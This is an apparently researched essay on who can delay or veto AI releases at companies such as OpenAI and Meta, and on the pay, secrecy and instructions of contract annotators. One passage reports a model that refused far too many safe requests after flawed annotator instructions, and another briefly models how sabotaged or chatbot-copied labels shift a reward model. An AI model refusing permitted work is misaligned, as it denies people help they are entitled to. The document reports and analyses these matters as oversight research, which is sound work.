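Three kinds of power are easy to confuse in these cases. An adviser can object, but the company can ignore the objection. Someone with the power to delay can hold up a release until others address the concern or overrule it. Someone with a veto can stop a release permanently.

| Case | Who objected, advised or approved | Power shown by the public evidence | Result |
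|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Model designers who tested it by hand | Advice | OpenAI launched it, then withdrew it within days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal testers, with a public explanation from the head of safety systems | The company stopped the launch, but it's unclear who decided | Canceled in September 2026 |
| Adult mode | The well-being council, employees and the head of product policy | Advice | Repeated delays, with no launch date by September 2026 |
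| Meta's chatbot standards | Legal, policy and engineering staff | Approval of the rules | Harmful rules stayed until Reuters asked about them |
| OpenAI's ethics work | Head of ethics | Research and advice, with no known veto | Left after less than a year |
| OpenAI's safety reports | David Robinson | Drafting of risk rules and reports, with no known veto | Resigned, calling for a different culture |

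The OpenAI cases contain no evidence that a policy writer, clinician or ethicist had a veto. This fits the interviews at other technology companies, where ethics staff usually had to persuade a product team that made the final decision. Such a veto could still exist without outsiders knowing, because companies rarely publish their approval procedures.

Someone in Robinson's position can have great influence over rules and little over a particular launch. The Preparedness Framework sets out which risks OpenAI must assess, so drafting it affects every major release. But others apply it, and in the spring of 2025 that was the job of the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI employees. A company spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the committee's head decided which safeguards were necessary (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). The framework didn't name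 the committee's members.

Employees may not know who has the power either. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so divided up that "I could never really tell what we had promised." A policy writer in that position would have trouble using even a real veto, because they might not know which commitments to enforce.

A launch can also stop without anyone using formal power. Errors in age prediction gave OpenAI a practical reason to delay adult mode, and an executive could not simply overrule it. An adviser who can express a concern as a measurable defect may therefore have a better chance of stopping a launch than one who relies on an ethical argument. The GPT-4o testers sensed that something was wrong but had no measurement to weigh against a successful trial.

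### Disputes that stay private

These cases are not a representative sample of staff advice. Reporters look for conflict, and employees whose advice the company followed have little reason to contact them. When a company accepts a clinician's objection without publicizing it, the public usually sees only a slightly better model.

The resulting bias could be large. Suppose staff raise 100 serious objections and a company accepts 80 of them. If newspapers report five of the 20 rejections but only two of the 80 acceptances, a reader would conclude that the company rejects 71% of serious objections (five of seven), when the real figure is 20%.

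The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because some employees never raise an objection they expect to lose, and others stay silent because they signed confidentiality agreements or fear for their jobs. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had parted with three employees for mishandling sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal described them as safety or alignment researchers. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as the company's chief futurist in July, replied that safety researchers shouldn't be free to reveal every technical secret, but that the kind of information mattered a great deal and OpenAI hadn't disclosed it. TechCrunch reported no connection between these dismissals and Robinson's resignation, according to Bot Mutiny.

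The Decoder and Engadget both relied on The Wall Street Journal for the council's objection and the 12% error rate, so their reports don't independently confirm either one. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is unusually frank about the testers' doubts, but the company was describing its own mistake and chose what to include.

Companies' published safety reports have a different bias, because they tend to describe faults that experts found and the company fixed. Combining them with press reports doesn't give a representative picture, since neither source covers routine advice. A company could provide a better record by listing the serious objections that staff and advisers raised before each launch, with its decision on each one. Even without names or technical details, such a list would show how often advice changed a decision.

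## Contract annotators and their distance from decisions

Contract annotators have even less access to company decisions than the staff and advisers whose objections made the news. Most work for a vendor, a company that supplies AI developers with people to write, compare and score answers. Together, their labels can change a model a great deal. But someone else writes the rules they apply, often without giving reasons, and the annotators may have no way to contact that person.

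### From the developer to the worker

Several companies can stand between an annotator and the AI developer. Google hires its raters through GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi, and GlobalLogic finds some of them through staffing agencies, according to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025). Shannon Wait, an organizer with the Alphabet Workers Union, estimates that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers from seven to ten contractors.

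More is known about the instructions OpenAI's contractors receive, because reporters have seen some of them. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who help improve ChatGPT by reading users' real conversations. For each task, a contractor reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several possible replies. According to one guide, an excellent reply is accurate and helpful, and its style is "clear, natural and appropriately warm." According to other documents, contractors also train ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. They therefore help carry out OpenAI's decision to reduce flattery, though they probably had no part in making it. Anthropic told Cox that it uses human review too.

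Other contractors check the raters' work, partly to catch people who use AI to do it. Their instructions are to judge the overall pattern and not to tell a rater why they suspect AI, as Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026). The stated reason is that raters who know the signs can hide them more easily. Withholding the reasons makes sense for catching cheats, but it leaves an honest rater who writes repetitively unable to answer the accusation.

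### Labeling harmful text in Kenya

In late 2021, OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, a San Francisco company with workers in Kenya, to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to build a toxic-content detector that became part of ChatGPT, according to Perrigo (2023) in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. About three dozen people worked in three teams, one for each subject. If the teams were equal in size and each passage got one label, each worker labeled on average about a twelfth of the detector's training examples for their team's subject.

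One worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label a story as sexual violence when the rape victim in it later seems to take part willingly. The document with her question doesn't contain an answer, and OpenAI declined to comment. A labeler who gets no answer has to guess, and if she guesses the same way every time, the detector learns her guess as though it were OpenAI's policy.

The workers and Sama gave different accounts of the conditions:

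| | Workers' account | Sama's account |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Hourly pay after tax | About $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counseling | Rare and unhelpful | Individual and group sessions at any time |

The first row matters for label quality because a worker with 250 passages has about two minutes for each, while one with 70 has nearly eight. Some passages were well over 1,000 words, which take about four minutes just to read. Workers would have struggled to read the longest ones in full if their own account is right, but would have had plenty of time if Sama's is. Perrigo doesn't report how often the detector made mistakes, so it is unclear whether the pace of labeling affected its accuracy.

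The evidence of harm to the workers is much stronger. All four whom Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for each worker's time, which Sama said also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets, that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that it had understood workers could refuse any task without penalty.

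### Experts who only supply data

Professional knowledge doesn't necessarily bring a worker closer to decisions. For *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022) interviewed 68 developers building AI for places with few resources. These developers needed experts such as farmers and radiologists, but treated them as data collectors and gave them standardized, repetitive tasks. When the data was poor, the developers blamed the experts, whom they considered lazy, corrupt or unwilling to follow instructions, and tried to improve the data through discipline. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan argue that developers should involve such experts in designing the data and the models.

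Their interviews were with developers, so they are better evidence of how developers saw the experts than of how well the experts worked. The projects were also very different from a frontier chatbot. But *What Makes An Expert?* (2024), a review of 112 publications on machine learning, similarly found that researchers often didn't define expertise and tended to use experts to extract textbook knowledge, for example through annotation. The review adds that experts with relatively high social standing are less exposed to exploitation. An attorney who earns $400 an hour is in a far better position than a farmer, even if neither decides what the model is for.

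Developers may also not learn the reasons behind experts' judgments. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a project in which experts on teaching contributed through a simulator. The experts could work at their own pace, and the development team valued their input, but the experts said that short written responses didn't convey their deeper reasoning about how to teach. A model trained on such responses might learn what a good teacher says without learning when to say it. A rubric preserves more of an expert's reasoning than a choice between two answers does, which may be one reason rubrics have worked comparatively well in training experiments.

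### Google's raters and xAI's tutors

In December 2024, Google changed how GlobalLogic's raters should handle prompts outside their expertise. Under the old guidelines, raters were supposed to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or math. Under the new ones, they should instead rate the parts they understand and note that they lack knowledge of the field, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to make the ratings more accurate by passing the prompt to someone better qualified.

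Google replied that raters also judge style and format, so the change wouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy. It said that ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help to measure how well its systems work. If so, poor ratings would make Google's measurements of Gemini less accurate without directly changing the model. They could still affect the product if Google used those measurements to choose between two versions. The notes could reduce this risk, but only if someone reads them or separates the ratings with notes from the rest.

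Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic also expected its content moderators to be 97% accurate while forbidding them to ask each other too many questions. The article doesn't explain how GlobalLogic measured accuracy. If accuracy meant agreement with a reviewer, a moderator who thought a rule was wrong would have a good reason to apply it anyway, and the developer would never see the disagreement.

The limit on questions followed a dispute over pay. In January 2025, Ricardo Levario and other union members sent their colleagues a survey about pay and working conditions. GlobalLogic then restricted its internal social channels and fired Levario in February. Eidelson (2025) reports in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* that the Alphabet Workers Union filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, alleging that GlobalLogic had illegally stopped workers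 from discussing their wages. Google said that Hitachi, as the employer, was responsible for working conditions, and that Google audits suppliers' compliance with its code of conduct. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer.

Levario, who had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade before becoming a "super rater," sometimes drafted detailed instructions used to train Google's products. Some contractors therefore help write rules, at least for single tasks. But this didn't give them job security. GlobalLogic had about 1,800 raters in January 2025 and about 1,400 by May. In September it fired almost 250 people after several had complained about differences in pay, according to AFP.

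Annotators at xAI worked directly for the developer. In 2025 the company laid off at least 500 of them by email on a Friday night, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators*. Gulf News reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up* that a Slack channel for annotators shrank from 1,500 members to just over 1,000. In the email, xAI said it no longer needed most of its generalists and would expand its team of specialists. Publicly, it said it would increase the number of specialists "10X."

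The layoffs surely changed whose judgments went into Grok's training, but neither article compares Grok's answers before and after them. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret because xAI also changed Grok's system prompt several times that year.

### Pay, secrecy and the use of AI

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year, and a quarter of workers relied on public assistance. About two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for time without tasks.

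Two of the findings concern conditions that could affect the quality of the labels. Among workers who had an estimated time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The union was trying to organize such workers, so its respondents may have been unhappier than most. The two groups conclude that these conditions lead to "higher-risk AI systems," but they base this on workers' answers, not on measurements of any system.

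By 2026, many annotators were professionals. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes corporate employees facing layoffs, underemployed writers, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find other jobs. Better pay doesn't always bring stability. For *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling* (2026), Bitter interviewed four people who had worked on contracts with Uber and Google. They earned more than in similar jobs but complained about scheduling and unexplained dismissals. Futurism reported that Mercor suddenly fired thousands of labelers, then rehired them for a similar project at considerably lower pay.

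Vendors watch their workers closely. Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, which the company says prevents them from cutting corners. In October 2026 Noyb, a European digital rights group, said it was filing complaints about how Scale AI's Outlier platform tracks its 900,000 workers (Euronews, *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?*, 2026).

Workers can say little about their employers. The contractors who spoke to Cox stayed anonymous because they weren't allowed to talk to the press. One crowdwork platform that Google used made workers give up the right to collective legal action, according to SOMO, a Dutch research organization. These restrictions make it harder for outsiders to learn which rules annotators find unworkable.

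Some annotators now use chatbots to do their work. OpenAI's projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, and one told Cox that colleagues use AI "all the time" and lose their jobs for it. Another, who had been dismissed for using it, said the work brought no joy or sense of contributing to society. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using AI this way and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst, but wasn't sure this made much difference when hundreds of others were also rating answers.

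### Whether these conditions change a model

Low pay and insecurity matter whether or not they affect the model. To find out whether they affect it, researchers would have to compare a model trained on labels from hurried or badly treated workers with one trained on labels from workers who had enough time and support. Perrigo, Cox and the union survey did not make this comparison.

A calculation with invented numbers suggests which problems would do the most damage. If 60% of careful annotators prefer a candid answer to a flattering one, the standard formula for training a reward model gives the candid answer an advantage of ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. The table shows what happens if one annotator in five stops judging carefully.

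| What one annotator in five does | Labels favoring the candid answer | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Judges carefully, like the others | 60% | 0.41 |
| Chooses at random | 58% | 0.32 |
| Deliberately chooses the answer they think is worse | 56% | 0.24 |
| Copies a chatbot that always prefers flattery | 48% | −0.08 |

The contractor who doubted that sabotage made much difference was partly right. Random choices weaken what the model learns without reversing it, and sabotage reverses it only if more than half of the annotators take part. The chatbot does more harm because its mistakes are all in the same direction. Real chatbots are rarely this biased, and companies deliberately use AI labels with good results. But a company that doesn't know which labels came from AI can't check them separately or give them less weight.

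A faulty instruction is especially harmful because every annotator who follows it makes the same mistake. In the clearest known case, Mu and colleagues at OpenAI gave annotators incomplete instructions, and the resulting model refused far too many safe requests. They had to correct the data and retrain the model. The annotators had followed the instructions they were given. Someone who knew the purpose of the data might have noticed what was missing, but an annotator who sees one prompt at a time has little chance to do so.

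There is also some evidence on forced agreement. In the experiment that compared women's and men's ratings, models trained on all the ratings were less toxic than models trained on majority votes. The engineers in that experiment removed the disagreement after the ratings were collected. Pressure on annotators to agree while they rate could have a similar effect, and it would be harder to detect because nobody would have recorded the minority view. For time limits, the evidence here is workers' own impressions, which justify running the experiment but can't replace it.

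### Ways to dispute a rule

Annotators can usually report a problem with a single task. Project Lily's contractors can escalate conversations that contain personal information or raise safety concerns, and Google's raters can add notes. It is much less clear how they would challenge the rule they are applying. OpenAI lets any employee propose a change to the Model Spec, but its contract annotators work for vendors.

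A simple remedy would be to let annotators tick a box when they have followed a rule but think it is wrong in that case. The label would still count, and policy writers could review the rules with the most ticks first. The developer could then revise one of those rules, have annotators relabel the affected answers, and train a second model on the new labels to see whether its behavior improved.

The clinical experts in OpenAI's 2024 workshops had more say than contract annotators, since they drafted rules and voted on them. Feng and colleagues later tested a drafting tool and measured a result of involving such experts, but they counted new written rules, not changes in a released model.

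Labelers' organizations have mostly fought for better treatment. AFP reports that one group in Kenya wants a code of conduct that guarantees fair pay, freedom of association, breaks and psychological support. OpenAI told AFP that it takes appropriate action when a contract is breached. The code might improve labels indirectly, since workers with secure jobs can more safely point out bad instructions.

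The most effective objection on record came from within a vendor. In February 2022, Sama began a separate pilot to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. Sama said OpenAI then sent further instructions that mentioned illegal categories. It said its East Africa team immediately raised concerns with executives, who ended the pilot and canceled the rest of Sama's work for OpenAI. OpenAI said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse and that there had been a miscommunication. Workers said their managers also attributed the cancellation to a critical TIME article about Sama's work for Facebook.

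The cancellation stopped the supply of labels eight months early. Most of the text labelers moved to lower-paid work and others lost their jobs, although some had told Sama they needed the work to support their families. Perrigo doesn't report that OpenAI changed any of its labeling rules as a result.
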